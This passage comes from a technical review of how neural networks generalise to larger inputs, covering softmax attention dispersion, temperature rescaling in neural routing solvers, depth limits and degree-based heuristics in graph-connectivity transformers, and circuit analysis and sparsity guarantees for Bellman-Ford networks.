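With illustrative values of r = 0.85 and θ = 0.1, this limit is about 14 squares. A researcher could try to estimate r and θ on 10 × 10 levels and predict the limit before testing larger levels. This would be difficult because the playable area is only 8 squares wide, and paths growing from both ends meet after a few squares, before they have faded much. Repeated updates may also refresh a path, so the decay may not be constant. Neither Sokoban paper reports such an estimate.

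## Checking whether attention stays sharp and activations stay in range

Forecasting the Sokoban network's reach would take two numbers that are hard to measure on small levels. A comparable limit for softmax attention requires only one, the logit spread, which researchers can measure at the training scale. The logit spread is the difference between the largest and smallest scores that an attention head gives to the items in its input, and it limits the share of attention that any single item can receive as the input grows.

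### The ceiling on attention to one item

Suppose a head scores n items, the largest score is M, the smallest is m, and the spread is d = M − m. The top item's share a is greatest when every other item has the smallest score. Dividing through by e^m then gives

$$a \le \frac{e^{M}}{e^{M} + (n-1)\,e^{m}} = \frac{e^{d}}{e^{d} + n - 1}$$

With d fixed, the ceiling eventually falls in proportion to 1/n. Veličković, Perivolaropoulos and colleagues (2025), in *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)*, prove a slightly looser bound, a ≤ e^d/n, and call the effect dispersion. Some networks divide all scores by a temperature θ before the softmax, which replaces d with d/θ.

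They also prove that dispersion must eventually occur in any transformer that attends over its whole input and draws its tokens from a finite vocabulary. The token inputs are bounded because there are finitely many of them. Feed-forward layers are continuous and attention outputs are weighted averages, so the activations also stay bounded however long the input is, and the spread of the attention scores has a maximum that doesn't depend on n. The proof only needs the inputs to lie in a closed, bounded set, so the same reasoning should apply to AM, whose cities lie in a unit square.

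Setting the ceiling to one half turns it into a forecast: one item can hold half the attention only up to

$$n = 1 + e^{d}$$

items. For a general share a, the limit is 1 + e^d(1 − a)/a, so the limit for holding 90% is about nine times lower.

Veličković and colleagues measured the spread of every head in Google's open language models Gemma 2B and Gemma 7B on a code file of about 4,000 tokens. The last column below applies the formula to their figures.

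| Heads | Spread | One item can hold half the attention up to |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B, smallest | 2.28 | about 11 items |
| Gemma 2B, average | 5.69 | about 297 |
| Gemma 2B, largest | 14.78 | about 2.6 million |
| Gemma 7B, smallest | 0.09 | 2 |
| Gemma 7B, average | 5.82 | about 338 |
| Gemma 7B, largest | 32.74 | about 170 trillion |

The limit grows exponentially with the spread d, so an error of only 0.69 in d changes the forecast by a factor of two. Averaging over heads also hides large differences. In Gemma 2B, heads one standard deviation below and above the average have limits of about 39 and 2,300 items.

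### Where the forecast can go wrong

The formula gives a ceiling on the top item's share of attention, and the actual share may be far lower. In the earlier example, the city that scores 5 points above 99 equal rivals reaches the ceiling only because all the rivals tie at the bottom. If the scores were spread evenly between the smallest and the largest, a head with a spread of 5.69 could keep half its attention on the top item only up to about 7 items, rather than the 297 that the ceiling allows.

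The top item's lead g over the runner-up gives a matching lower bound on its share of attention. Every other item scores at most M − g, so the top item's share is at least e^g/(e^g + n − 1), which is at least half for up to 1 + e^g items. Using all the scores gives a closer estimate. If u_j is the score of item j and r is the average of e^(u_j − M) over the other items, the top item's share is exactly 1/(1 + (n − 1)r). If added items resemble the existing ones, this share falls below half when n exceeds about 1 + 1/r.

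The spread itself may also change with size. Vasylenko, Pitorro and colleagues (2025), in *Long-Context Generalization with Sparse Attention*, note that for scores drawn independently from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, the expected range grows roughly as

$$2\sigma\sqrt{2\ln n}$$

Going from 100 to 1,000 items would widen the spread of attention scores by about 22%. If the spread was 5.69 at 100 items, the ceiling formula would then give a limit of about 1,060 items instead of 297. Yet the top item's share of attention would fall from roughly 10% to 2%, because some of the new items would also score highly. In deep networks the spread can also shrink, because when a layer's attention flattens, its outputs move towards a common average and the next layer's inputs become more alike.

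Finally, a head may not need to be sharp. Veličković and colleagues call a function sharp if its output depends on a fixed number of items, however long the input is. Taking the maximum of a list is sharp by this definition, but taking the average isn't. On the 4,000-token file, a Gemma 2B head with the average spread could give no token more than 7% of its attention, so good performance can't always require a head to put half its attention on one token. A head that needs to concentrate on k items rather than one has a limit k times as high, k(1 + e^d). To apply the forecast, a researcher therefore has to know what the head does.

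### Picking the largest item from a set

Veličković and colleagues tested a task that does need sharp attention. Each item in a set has a random priority between 0 and 1 and belongs to one of ten classes, and the network must predict the class of the item with the highest priority. The network has a single attention head, so that head must find the right item. They trained it with ten random seeds on sets of 5 to 16 items.

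They also tried a correction called adaptive temperature, which lowers the temperature when attention looks too flat. It computes the entropy of the attention weights, H = −Σ a_j ln a_j, which is zero when one item has all the attention and ln n when n items share it equally. A fitted polynomial then converts H into a temperature, which the network uses only if it is below 1. The correction leaves the trained weights unchanged.

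| Items in the set | Ordinary softmax | Adaptive temperature |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 98.6% | 98.6% |
| 64 | 94.3% | 94.5% |
| 256 | 81.3% | 82.1% |
| 1,024 | 53.8% | 57.7% |
| 4,096 | 22.6% | 24.9% |
| 16,384 | 12.4% | 14.0% |

Guessing would give 10% accuracy. Plots of the head's weights show sharp attention on small sets and nearly uniform attention on the largest ones. With breakdown defined as accuracy falling below 50%, interpolation gives a breakdown size of about 1,180 items for ordinary softmax and 1,370 with adaptive temperature, an increase of about 16%. This small gain suggests that flat attention is not the only problem, or that adaptive temperature does little to correct it.

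A temperature of zero would give all the attention to the top-scoring item. Veličković and colleagues argue against using this in a trained network, because a head becomes sharp by growing large weights, which encourages overfitting and makes the wrong item more likely to score highest.

In a harder test, they fine-tuned Gemma 2B on text versions of the thirty CLRS-30 algorithms. Adding adaptive temperature only after training did not work well, partly because a number often spans several tokens, so attention should not concentrate on a single token. When they also used it during fine-tuning, accuracy improved on nearly all thirty algorithms.

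### Clipped scores in AM and POMO

In AM, the last step of the decoder limits the score of each candidate city. Kool and colleagues pass the raw score through a tanh function and multiply by 10:

$$u_j = 10 \tanh\!\left(\frac{q \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)$$

The scores lie between −10 and 10, so they differ by at most 20. By the formula, one city could still get half the probability among about 485 million candidates, so the clip can't explain why AM gets worse at 1,000 cities. POMO keeps AM's decoder design, and some later versions raise the limit from 10 to 50, which loosens the bound further.

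Flat final probabilities do no harm under greedy decoding, because only the order of the scores matters and tanh preserves it. Under sampling, they can lead the policy to pick lower-scoring cities, and these picks add up on larger maps. If the best city always scored 10 points above the rest, and the rest all tied, a sampled tour would pick a city other than the best one about 0.2 times on a 100-city map and about 22 times on a 1,000-city map.

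If dispersion harms greedy tours, it has to act before the decoder scores the cities. AM's encoder heads have no clip, and neither do the heads the decoder uses to gather information from the cities before scoring them, so their spread has to be measured. One city can hold half of a head's attention only if the spread is at least ln 99, or 4.6, among 100 cities, and at least 6.9 among 1,000. Heads with a spread between these two values can be sharp at the training scale but not at 1,000 cities, unless their spread grows. One pass over some 100-city maps would identify them.

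LEHD is less exposed in one respect. As the tour proceeds, its decoder processes fewer cities, so the ceiling rises.

### Attention on larger maps

Most published evidence on routing comes from measurements on the larger maps themselves, so it is useful for diagnosing failures rather than predicting them. *Size Generalization for Diffusion Routing Solvers* (Davidovitch, Meirom and colleagues, 2026) studies a solver that scores all possible legs of a tour and builds the route from those scores. The paper compares two encoders trained on 100-city maps, a plain transformer and a modified one called the Graph Transformer, using attention averaged over all layers. Both gave more attention to nearby cities on 100-city maps, but only the Graph Transformer still did so at 1,000 cities. It computes its queries and keys from each city's nearest neighbours, which builds local structure into the attention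 scores.

Keeping attention local helped, but fine-tuning on larger maps mattered more. In tests on 500 cities after initial training on 100, the gap was 0.329% with the full method, 0.521% with the plain transformer, and 2.71% without fine-tuning on 500-city maps. The plain transformer also received that fine-tuning, which may have repaired some of the damage from losing local attention.

*From Comparison to Selection* (Lassoued, Tertia and colleagues, 2026) measured the entropy of the AM decoder's choices on the CVRP, with vehicle capacity held at 30 so that only the number of customers changed. On 100-customer instances, a policy trained at 20 customers had about twice the entropy of one trained at 100, and its routes were 5.23% longer. But on 50-customer instances, the policy trained at 100 had slightly lower entropy than the one trained at 50 and still produced longer routes, so entropy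 alone would have ranked these two in the wrong order.

Wang, Jia and colleagues (2024), in *Distance-aware Attention Reshaping*, offer an explanation that doesn't depend on the softmax. When a POMO-based solver trained on 100 nodes runs on 1,000, many more nodes get high scores. They suggest this happens because a good candidate now has close neighbours that look just as good, and because nodes in unfamiliar positions can get high scores by accident. If this is right, the scores themselves become less informative, and a sharper softmax would not restore the correct ranking of nodes.

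### Rescaling the scores

Several routing studies change the scores of a trained solver and measure whether its tours improve. This tests more directly whether flat attention causes longer tours. Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Generalization of Neural Vehicle Routing Problem Solvers*, start from the entropy of the attention weights:

$$H = \ln \sum_j e^{u_j} - \sum_j a_j u_j \;\ge\; (\ln n + m) - M = \ln n - d$$

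The sum inside the logarithm is at least n·e^m, and the average score is at most M. If d stays constant, which Xiao and colleagues explicitly assume, this minimum rises with ln n. They therefore multiply all attention scores by

$$\lambda = \frac{\ln n}{\ln n_{\text{train}}}$$

For a solver trained at 100 cities, λ is 1.15 at 200 cities and 1.5 at 1,000.

The same factor can't be right for every head. To keep the ceiling on one item's share about where it was during training, the rescaled spread λd has to equal d + ln(n/n_train), which gives

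$$\lambda = 1 + \frac{\ln(n/n_{\text{train}})}{d}$$

This matches the rule of Xiao and colleagues only when the spread d equals ln n_train, which is 4.6 for training on 100 cities. At 1,000 cities, a head with a spread of 5.69 would need a factor of 1.40, and a head with a spread of 2.28 would need 2.01. Spreads measured at the training scale could therefore give each head its own correction.

Even the uniform rule has a large effect. *Efficient Decoder Scaling Strategy for Neural Routing Solvers* (2026) applied it at test time to three solvers trained on 100-city maps. Performance on 1,000-city maps improved by a relative 46% for the baseline, 45% for a version with 42 layers instead of 6, and 33% for a version four times as wide. Since the learned weights stayed the same, the way attention scales with size must account for a substantial part of these solvers' losses, although more than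 half of the loss remained in each case.

The benefit was smaller in Lassoued and colleagues' experiments. For AM trained at 20 customers and tested at 100, the correction reduced the excess length from 5.23% to 3.83%. Between 50 and 100 customers, it reduced the 0.55% excess by only 0.03 percentage points.

Wang and colleagues adjust each score by the node's distance instead of scaling all scores by a common factor. Before clipping, they add −ln ℓ to the score of each of the 100 nearest nodes, where ℓ is the distance from the current node, and −ℓ to the scores of the others. If two of the nearest nodes lie 0.02 and 0.10 away, the closer one's score rises by 1.6 more than the other's. Unlike a temperature on the final scores, this adjustment can change the order of the scores and therefore the tour that greedy decoding produces. It also supplies knowledge that the solver may never have learned,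 so an improvement doesn't show that dispersion was the original fault.

Other designs avoid the ceiling. Vasylenko and colleagues replace softmax with α-entmax, which gives exactly zero weight to items that score far enough below the top. By definition, the top item receives all the attention once it leads every other item by 1/(α − 1) points, or 2 points for α = 1.5. Adding more low-scoring items then changes nothing. The number to check in such a network at the training scale is therefore the top item's lead over the runner-up.

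### When activations leave the training range

Changing the problem size can also move a network's activations to values that its later layers never received in training. AM's decoder uses the average of all city embeddings as a summary of the map, and this average varies less between maps when there are more cities. If the embeddings were independent, its variance would fall fivefold, from 0.0014 at 20 customers to about 0.0003 at 100. Lassoued and colleagues measured 0.0003 to 0.0004, so a forecast based on the variance at 20 customers would have been close.

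The effect depends on whether the problem shrinks or grows. A policy trained at 100 customers has only processed summaries from a narrow range, and at 20 customers many summaries fall outside that range. Replacing the plain average with a learned one cut the excess length at 20 customers from 7.77% to 6.86%. When a policy trained at 20 customers is tested at 100, the summaries move towards the middle of the training range, and the same replacement made the result 0.60 points worse.

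*Latent Space Representations of Neural Algorithmic Reasoners* (Mirjanić, Pascanu and Veličković, 2023) examines both range and precision in a simplified message-passing network trained to imitate Bellman-Ford. The network's only non-linear step is taking the maximum of the incoming messages.

Accuracy fell from 93% to 87% when each pair of nodes in the test graphs was connected with probability 0.25 instead of 0.5, which made shortest paths longer. Accuracy recovered when the edge weights of the sparser graphs were scaled down to bring distances back into range, so the large distance values caused the drop, not the sparser structure. The error rate rose steadily as predicted distances increased from 0.75 to 1.5, and every prediction with a distance above 1.5 was wrong.

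A user can check for this failure without correct answers by recording the range of distances at the training scale and counting how many predictions on the new graphs fall outside it. If the graph generator is known, the user could estimate the expected distances by simulation before the new graphs exist. Larger graphs do not always have larger distances. If each pair of nodes keeps the same chance of being connected, a larger graph has more short routes, so distances tend to shrink.

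Mirjanić and colleagues multiply all embeddings by 0.9 after every step so that slightly oversized values drift back into range. This decay also weakens information the network may need later, since a value shrinks to 35% of its original size after ten steps.

### Near ties and the softmax aggregator

The same network also made mistakes when two paths had similar lengths, a failure that Mirjanić and colleagues call loss of resolution. Almost every node with a wrong final answer had the right answer at some earlier step, before the network replaced it. The researchers suspect that the maximum causes this, because during training it sends a correction only through the message it selects. If that message is slightly worse than the alternative, the network gets no signal that the alternative would have been better.

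They therefore replaced the maximum with a softmax-weighted average of the messages at a temperature of 0.01, so that two nearly tied messages both receive a training signal. They tested this aggregator and the decay on all thirty CLRS-30 algorithms with a stronger network, Triplet-GMPNN.

| | Unmodified | Softmax | Decay | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithms on which it scored best | 11 | 8 | 2 | 9 |
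| Algorithms on which it beat the unmodified network | – | 15 | 10 | 11 |

The diagnosis has better support than the remedies, because it rests on a direct test with rescaled weights and on the pattern of errors. Mirjanić and colleagues point out that a modified version came first on 19 of 30 algorithms, but they compared three modified versions with one original, so a modified version would come first on 22 or 23 if all four were equally good. The softmax aggregator alone beat the original on half the algorithms, and on 18 in a plainer message-passing network. Some gains were large, such as a rise in accuracy from 9% to 26% on the Floyd-Warshall shortest-path algorithm, but accuracy on insertion sort fell from 69% to 61%.

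The softmax aggregator also brings dispersion into a network that did not have it. A maximum is equally sharp for any number of messages, but a softmax isn't. The low temperature keeps the damage small. From the entropy identity above, with scores equal to messages divided by the temperature T, the weighted average falls short of the true maximum by at most

$$T \ln n$$

With T = 0.01, this is 0.028 for 16 messages, 0.042 for 64 and 0.074 for 1,600. The error is largest when many messages nearly tie, which tends to happen more in larger graphs, and it can build up over many steps. The change may therefore help a network learn to separate close values but make it less exact on very large graphs.

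### Attention at zero temperature

One way to avoid this conflict is to train with soft attention and then read the result with a hard maximum. *Attention at Absolute Zero* (Mohsenvand, 2026) shows when this works. It distinguishes three failures: dispersion, loss of resolution, and carried error, in which a looped network passes a slightly inaccurate state from one step to the next.

To isolate dispersion, he set a layer's weights by hand for the card game SET, where the task was to find two cards on the table that complete a set with a third. With the temperature tuned for 8 cards, the layer first made errors at 48 cards, but at zero temperature it made none at any size.

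Failures are harder to fix when the attention scores are learned. Mohsenvand retrained the softmax network for the largest-item task 20 times and evaluated it with the attention temperature set to zero. Accuracy on sets of 4,096 items was 36.3%, compared with the 22.6% that Veličković and colleagues measured with ordinary softmax. Sharper attention may therefore help, but most of the errors remained.

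He traced the remaining errors to small biases. Each trained network favoured some classes of item over others, by between 0.0019 and 0.0060 of the priority range. This rarely matters among 16 random items, where the top two priorities differ by 0.059 on average, but among 4,096 items they differ by only 0.00024. The bias exceeds the average difference once there are more than about 170 to 530 items, depending on the network.

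These biases alone predicted each network's zero-temperature accuracy at 4,096 items to within 0.5 percentage points. This is close to a strict forecast because an item's score in this network doesn't depend on the other items, so a researcher can measure the bias without running the network on any large set. But the test covers only one architecture and one simple task. It predicts accuracy under zero-temperature reading, not under the network's normal softmax, and Mohsenvand used it to explain a failure that was already known.

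He then built a network that compares priorities directly instead of learning a score for each item. When he trained it with a soft count of the comparisons, its accuracy fell to 42% at 4,096 items. The same weights evaluated at zero temperature were right on at least 99.96% of sets at every size, so in this case the network had learned the right comparisons and dispersion alone caused the errors. A version trained at zero temperature was right on at least 99.95% of sets of up to 16,384 items, a thousand times its training size, with all ten seeds.

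Carried error needs a different check. In a looped network that learned depth-first search, the right answer led the best wrong one by about 15 points at the depths covered in training. Deeper in the search, the lead shrank to between 4.4 and −0.6, and wherever it fell below zero the answer was wrong. Mohsenvand's full design avoids this drift by passing only yes-or-no results between steps and rebuilding everything else from the input. (The number of steps a network needs for long paths is a separate limit.)

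On CLRS-30, a version that keeps some continuous values averaged 97.04%, compared with 96.64% for the best earlier model, FloydNet. The fully discrete version was right on every test input for 9 of the 12 algorithms that use numbers only by comparing them.

Discrete states also allow a stronger forecast. Mohsenvand trained small layers of this type to chain together family relationships that a language model had read from text. For all 23 layers that learned the task, checks on the trained weights proved that the layer is correct for inputs of any size, provided the relationships contain no cycles and the language model reads them correctly.

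A routing solver could not simply adopt this design. The layer stores a state for every pair of items, and its computation per step grows with the cube of the number of items, so going from 100 to 1,000 cities would multiply that computation by 1,000. Knowing which of any two distances is larger is also not enough to find the shortest tour, because a tour's length is a sum of distances.

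## Finding the depth limits and shortcuts of graph-algorithm networks

When the answer depends on a long path, a network needs enough layers as well as sharp attention, because each layer can carry information only a limited distance. A network with a given number of layers must fail beyond some path length, whatever its weights. *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity* (Ye, Fu and colleagues, 2026) calculates this limit, called the network's capacity, for one task. It also examines why trained networks often fail well within that limit.

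The task is to predict, for every pair of nodes in a graph, whether any path connects them. The input is the adjacency matrix A, which has a 1 where two nodes share an edge and a 0 where they don't. The diagonal is all 1s because each node counts as its own neighbour. The matrix has one column per node, and a given network accepts only a fixed number of nodes, so scale here means path length. It is measured by the graph's diameter, which is the longest of the shortest paths between connected nodes.

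### Why L layers reach 3^L steps

Multiplying A by itself extends its reach. An entry of A^k counts the walks of k steps between two nodes, and because a walk may stay in place, the entry is positive whenever the nodes are at most k steps apart. In a chain of five nodes, a–b–c–d–e, the row for node a is:

| | a | b | c | d | e |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A² | 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
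| A³ | 4 | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0 |

A network that computes A³ can tell that a and d are connected, but not a and e.

Ye and colleagues analyse a simplified network, the Disentangled Transformer, in which each layer appends its result to the existing activations:

$$h_0 = [\,I,\ A\,], \qquad h_\ell = \Big[\,h_{\ell-1},\ \tfrac{1}{n}\,\mathrm{ReLU}\big(h_{\ell-1} W_\ell\, h_{\ell-1}^{\top}\big)\, h_{\ell-1}\Big]$$

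Here, I is the identity matrix, n is the number of nodes, and W_ℓ holds the weights of layer ℓ. ReLU, which sets negative numbers to zero, replaces the softmax, so attention dispersion plays no part. The output is the sum of all the n × n blocks in the last h.

The activations appear three times in the formula for a new block. If they already contain A^m and W_ℓ is the identity matrix, the layer produces A^m · A^m · A^m = A^{3m}. The reach therefore triples with each layer, from 1 to 3, 9 and 27 steps, while a message-passing network gains only one step per layer.

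No choice of non-negative weights does better on every graph. Suppose first that the network never links two unconnected nodes. For node i to use information from node k, both must already hold information about some common node a. If information has travelled at most r steps so far, a is at most r steps from both i and k. Node k can pass on information about nodes up to r steps away from it, so i can receive information about nodes at most 3r steps away.

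In the other case, some weights link unconnected nodes, which could carry information further. Ye and colleagues show that this causes errors on other graphs. They take the few nodes that produce a false link and place them in a new graph beside a separate chain of length 3^L + 1, where the false link remains. Either way, the network makes a mistake on some graph of diameter 3^L + 1.

In their measurements, a two-layer network trained on random 24-node graphs was at least 99% accurate on pairs up to 9 steps apart and unreliable beyond that. A three-layer network trained on 64-node graphs had a limit of 27 steps. They did not force the weights to be non-negative. An ordinary two-layer transformer also had a limit of 9 steps.

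### Two chains within capacity

The number of layers alone is enough to predict a strict upper limit on the path lengths a network can handle reliably. For example, a two-layer network of this kind can't be reliable on all graphs with paths of 10 steps. But a trained network can fail on paths much shorter than its limit.

Ye and colleagues trained ordinary two-layer transformers on a billion random graphs of 20 nodes, in which each pair of nodes shared an edge with probability 0.08. The networks were almost perfect on new graphs from the same source. But when they were tested on graphs made of two separate chains of ten nodes, they got every pair right in almost none of the graphs, even though the longest path was 9 steps, exactly the capacity of two layers. The same happened on graphs made of two separate cliques, groups of ten nodes that all share edges with one another.

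Like the whole-graph scores for breadth-first search, this score is strict: a network with 99% accuracy on the 190 pairs and independent errors would get only about 15% of graphs fully right. The accuracy figures by distance are more lenient because only connected pairs have a distance, so a network that called every pair connected would score 100%. Two chains also test whether the network recognises that 100 pairs are not connected.

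The chains mainly change how the edges are arranged. They aren't a clean test of longer inputs, because random 20-node graphs can also contain paths of 9 steps.

### The algorithmic and heuristic parts of the weights

To explain the failure, Ye and colleagues split the weights of the Disentangled Transformer into two parts. They assume that the weights are non-negative and that relabelling the nodes only relabels each layer's output. Each n × n block of weights must then be a multiple of the identity matrix plus a multiple of J, the matrix filled with 1s. In a one-layer network, the attention scores S become

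$$S = \underbrace{a_0 I + a_1 A + a_2 A^2}_{\text{algorithmic part}} + \underbrace{b_0 \mathbf{1}\mathbf{1}^{\top} + b_1 \mathbf{1} d^{\top} + b_2\, d\mathbf{1}^{\top} + b_3\, d d^{\top}}_{\text{heuristic part}}$$

where **1** is a column of 1s and d lists each node's degree, its number of neighbours including itself. The output is I + A + S(I + A)/n.

The algorithmic part multiplies adjacency matrices, as in the five-node chain. The heuristic part uses only the nodes' degrees, not which nodes are neighbours. Its last term scores a pair of nodes by multiplying their degrees. In a graph of two separate triangles, every node has degree 3, so every pair scores 9, including pairs from different triangles. The two ends of the five-node chain have degree 2 and score only 4, although a path connects them. This rule often works on random graphs, where nodes with many neighbours tend to belong to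 the same large component.

Whether training strengthens the heuristic depends on which pairs it helps. Let p_ij be the predicted probability that i and j are connected, and let D_ij be the amount by which a small increase in the heuristic weights raises that pair's score. The loss then changes in proportion to

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{\text{unconnected}} D_{ij} \;-\; \sum_{\text{connected}} \frac{1-p_{ij}}{p_{ij}}\, D_{ij}\Big]$$

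Training weakens the heuristic when this quantity is positive and strengthens it when it is negative. The factor is only 0.01 for a connected pair with p = 0.99, but 99 for one with p = 0.01. For connected pairs beyond capacity, the algorithmic part can't raise the score, so their p stays low and they strongly reinforce the heuristic.

Early in training, most connected pairs still have a low p, and both parts grow. In the one-layer experiment, this phase lasted about 200 of 10,000 steps. The algorithmic part then kept growing, while the heuristic part shrank but did not disappear.

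### The weight split as a forecast

The split suggests a number that a researcher could calculate without running the network on any new graph. The "energy" of the weights is the sum of their squares, and the algorithmic part's share is

$$\frac{\langle W,\ \hat{A} \otimes I \rangle}{\lVert W \rVert^2}$$

where Â ⊗ I is the algorithmic part of the closest matrix that splits exactly. Ye and colleagues varied the proportion of training graphs beyond capacity and tested the resulting networks on two-chain graphs. The networks were perfect once the algorithmic share exceeded roughly 90%, so the heuristic part does not have to vanish completely.

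These energy shares come from one-layer networks trained on 8-node graphs, so they do not establish a 90% threshold for two-layer networks on the ten-node chains. The threshold also comes from the same kind of chain test that it would be used to predict, so it still needs to be tested on networks that were not used to find it.

It probably depends on the number of nodes as well. In the simplest case, with W = aI + bJ, the algorithmic share is

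$$\frac{a^2 + ab}{a^2 + 2ab + n b^2}$$

If b is 7.5% of a, the share falls from 90% for 8 nodes to 85% for 20 and 71% for 64, because the matrix of 1s has more entries in a larger network and takes up more of the energy with the same coefficients. Another problem is that an ordinary transformer's weights need not split in this way at all.

### Restricting the training graphs

If graphs beyond capacity strengthen the heuristic, leaving them out should weaken it. When Ye and colleagues trained the one-layer network only on graphs of diameter 3 or less, the algorithmic share rose to nearly 100%. They then repeated the ordinary two-layer experiment with training graphs of diameter 9 or less. The new network did well on the two ten-node chains and improved on the two cliques.

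A limit that is too low causes a different failure. They trained one-layer networks, whose capacity is 3, with three different limits on the diameter of the training graphs:

| Largest diameter in training | Chains of length 2 | Chains of length 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | Learned | Failed |
| 3 | Learned | Learned |
| 4 | Struggled | Struggled |

Training on diameter 2 is the clearest test of size generalisation in the study, because the chains of length 3 are longer than any path in training. The network failed even though it had enough capacity.

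The weight split alone might not have revealed this. In the formula for S, A³ can come only from the coefficient a₂. If a₂ is zero, the output contains no power above A² and the network reaches only two steps, even when the algorithmic share is 100%. Training on graphs of diameter 2 need not favor a₂ over a₁, because A² already connects every pair that should be connected. A forecaster would have to check the individual coefficients as well as their total. A corollary in the paper states that purely algorithmic weights reach the full capacity, but the lemma it cites shows only that they cannot exceed it.

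The same problem may explain why adding layers did not fix the ordinary transformers' failure on the ten-node chains. Three layers have a capacity of 27, and no path in a 20-node graph is longer than 19 steps, so training graphs beyond capacity can't have caused the failure. But no training graph was at capacity either, which was also true in the diameter-2 experiment. A network's depth therefore has to suit the path lengths in its training data, and more depth isn't always safer.

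### A Bellman-Ford circuit with ten connections

The weight split relies on a special architecture. He and colleagues developed a more general method, MINAR, which searches a trained graph network for a circuit, a small set of connections between neurons that can do the work of the whole network. They applied it to the two-layer Bellman-Ford network described earlier (trained on up to 6 nodes, tested on up to 200). MINAR works as follows:

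1. Run the network on a graph and on a corrupted copy. In the copy, all edge weights are zero and the starting values are swapped, so the source looks unreachable and every other node looks like a source.
2. For each connection, multiply the change in the sending neuron's activation by the gradient of the loss at the receiving neuron. Averaged over nodes and graphs, this estimates how much the output would change if that connection carried the corrupted value.
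3. Take the connections with the highest scores and extend each into a complete path from input to output.

The gradient gives all the scores from two forward passes and one backward pass, without removing the network's 18,240 connections one at a time.

The circuit has 10 connections. On its own, it had a relative error of 0.0545 on the test graphs, slightly below the full network's 0.0578. Removing it raised the error to about 21,871. Networks trained from four other random seeds contained circuits that worked the same way but used different neurons, so a forecast based on particular neurons would fail on a retrained copy.

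He and colleagues calculated the scores on the large test graphs, so the result is a diagnosis. But ranking the connections by weight size, which needs no graphs, found the same circuit. A user could therefore have looked for this circuit before testing the network on a larger graph.

The circuit took much longer to reach its final size than the network took to generalise:

| Training epoch | Connections in the circuit | Circuit's error |
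|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 73 | 0.0578 |
| 2,000 | 31 | 0.0565 |
| End of training | 10 | 0.0545 |

The full network already did well on large graphs at about epoch 1,000. The L1 penalty used in training, which pushes weights towards zero, kept removing connections until about epoch 3,000. The circuit shrank by 86% while its error fell by only 6%. A forecast based on circuit size would therefore have greatly underestimated how reliable the network was at epoch 1,000.

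Overlap between circuits is also a poor guide to how accuracy changes as graphs grow. He and colleagues trained another network on seven tasks from SALSA-CLRS and CLRS-30 and compared its accuracy on graphs of 16 and 80 nodes. The circuits for depth-first search, bridges and articulation points (nodes whose removal would split the graph) overlapped strongly. On the larger graphs, accuracy fell from 71% to 36% for depth-first search but rose from 79% to 88% for bridges and from 95% to 97% for articulation points. These accuracies measure different kinds of answers, but accuracy can still rise on one task and fall on another when the two share much of a circuit.

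### A shortcut for breadth-first search

MINAR also exposed a shortcut. He and colleagues trained a network on two tasks at once: finding shortest distances and deciding which nodes are reachable from the source. Breadth-first search solves the second task without using distances, but the network reused its distance calculation. Its score for "reachable" was

$$s = 2.6463 - 0.2927\,h$$

where h is the network's internal value for the distance. A positive score means that the node is reachable. The rule works because unreachable nodes start with a distance of 1,000, which gives a strongly negative score.

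The shortcut did not predict any errors in the published tests. The full network classified reachability correctly for 100% of nodes in the test set, compared with 82% for always answering "reachable". He and colleagues say that even a large out-of-distribution test set does not reveal the shortcut.

The formula implies that the network should wrongly call reachable nodes unreachable when their internal distance h exceeds about 9.0 (2.6463/0.2927), where the score reaches zero. A reachable node gets a probability of 85% at an internal distance of 3, but only 4% at 20. The weights for the distance output should provide the scale needed to convert this cutoff into actual distances. A researcher could then test the prediction by multiplying all the edge weights by a constant, which changes every distance but leaves reachability the same. He and colleagues do not report such a test. The predicted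 failure depends on total distance, so a small graph with heavy edges could trigger it and a very large graph with light edges might not.

A network can also use an unexpected method that is not obviously a shortcut. In *Spectral Journey*, Cohen, Gromov and colleagues (2025) trained two-layer language models to write out shortest paths in graphs of 3 to 10 nodes. The models appeared to place the edges in a space where distance reflects how closely they are connected, then choose edges that lead towards the target. A hand-written version of this method was right 99.32% of the time, compared with 99.42% for the model. They found no evidence of a step-by-step method like Bellman-Ford, so a depth limit worked out for Bellman-Ford would be the wrong forecast for these models.

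One way to check for such differences is to build a network that runs the right algorithm and compare its weights, internal vectors and behaviour with those of a trained network. *Quantifying Mechanistic Gaps in Algorithmic Reasoning via Neural Compilation* (2025) does this for breadth-first search, depth-first search and Bellman-Ford by writing each algorithm directly into a graph network's parameters.

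### Guarantees for sparse networks

The ten connections in the Bellman-Ford circuit match a number that theory had predicted. Nerem, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Graph neural networks extrapolate out-of-distribution for shortest paths*, study networks that combine messages by taking their minimum. They train on a small, specially chosen set of graphs with the loss

$$\mathcal{L} = \text{mean absolute error} + \eta \times (\text{number of non-zero parameters})$$

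A network with L layers, using small internal networks of m layers each, needs at least mL + mK + K non-zero parameters to learn K steps of Bellman-Ford. When L, K and m all equal 2, this minimum is 10, so the lowest possible loss is known in advance to be 10η.

Suppose a trained network's loss is within ε of this minimum and the training set has M reachable nodes in total. If

$$\varepsilon < \eta < \frac{1}{2M(mL + mK + K)}$$

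then every distance that the network computes lies within a factor of 1 ± Mε of the true K-step distance. This holds for graphs with any number of nodes, provided the edge weights add up to less than the value that marks a node as unreachable. In the two-step case, the conditions keep Mε below 1/20, so the guaranteed error is always less than 5%.

This is a forecast in the strict sense, because it needs only the training graphs and the parameters. But one extra non-zero parameter raises the loss by η, which is more than ε, so a network with 11 non-zero parameters gets no guarantee even if it is perfectly accurate. The 73-connection circuit at epoch 1,000 would not have qualified, even though it already worked on large graphs. So a higher loss does not show that a network will fail, although a low loss proves that it will generalise.

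The guarantee covers graphs with any number of nodes, but only for K-step distances, where a K-step distance is the length of the shortest route with at most K edges. In the 2025 abstract, Nerem and colleagues claimed extrapolation to arbitrary shortest-path problems of any size, while in the 2026 version they state the guarantee for K-step distances. To handle longer paths, they feed the output back into the network. The table shows the relative error of a two-step network after one pass and after three, with and without an L1 penalty in training, on test graphs whose nodes have five neighbours on average.

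| Nodes | One pass, no penalty | One pass, with penalty | Three passes, no penalty | Three passes, with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.02% | 0.36% | 6.17% | 0.22% |
| 500 | 2.42% | 0.36% | 8.81% | 0.29% |
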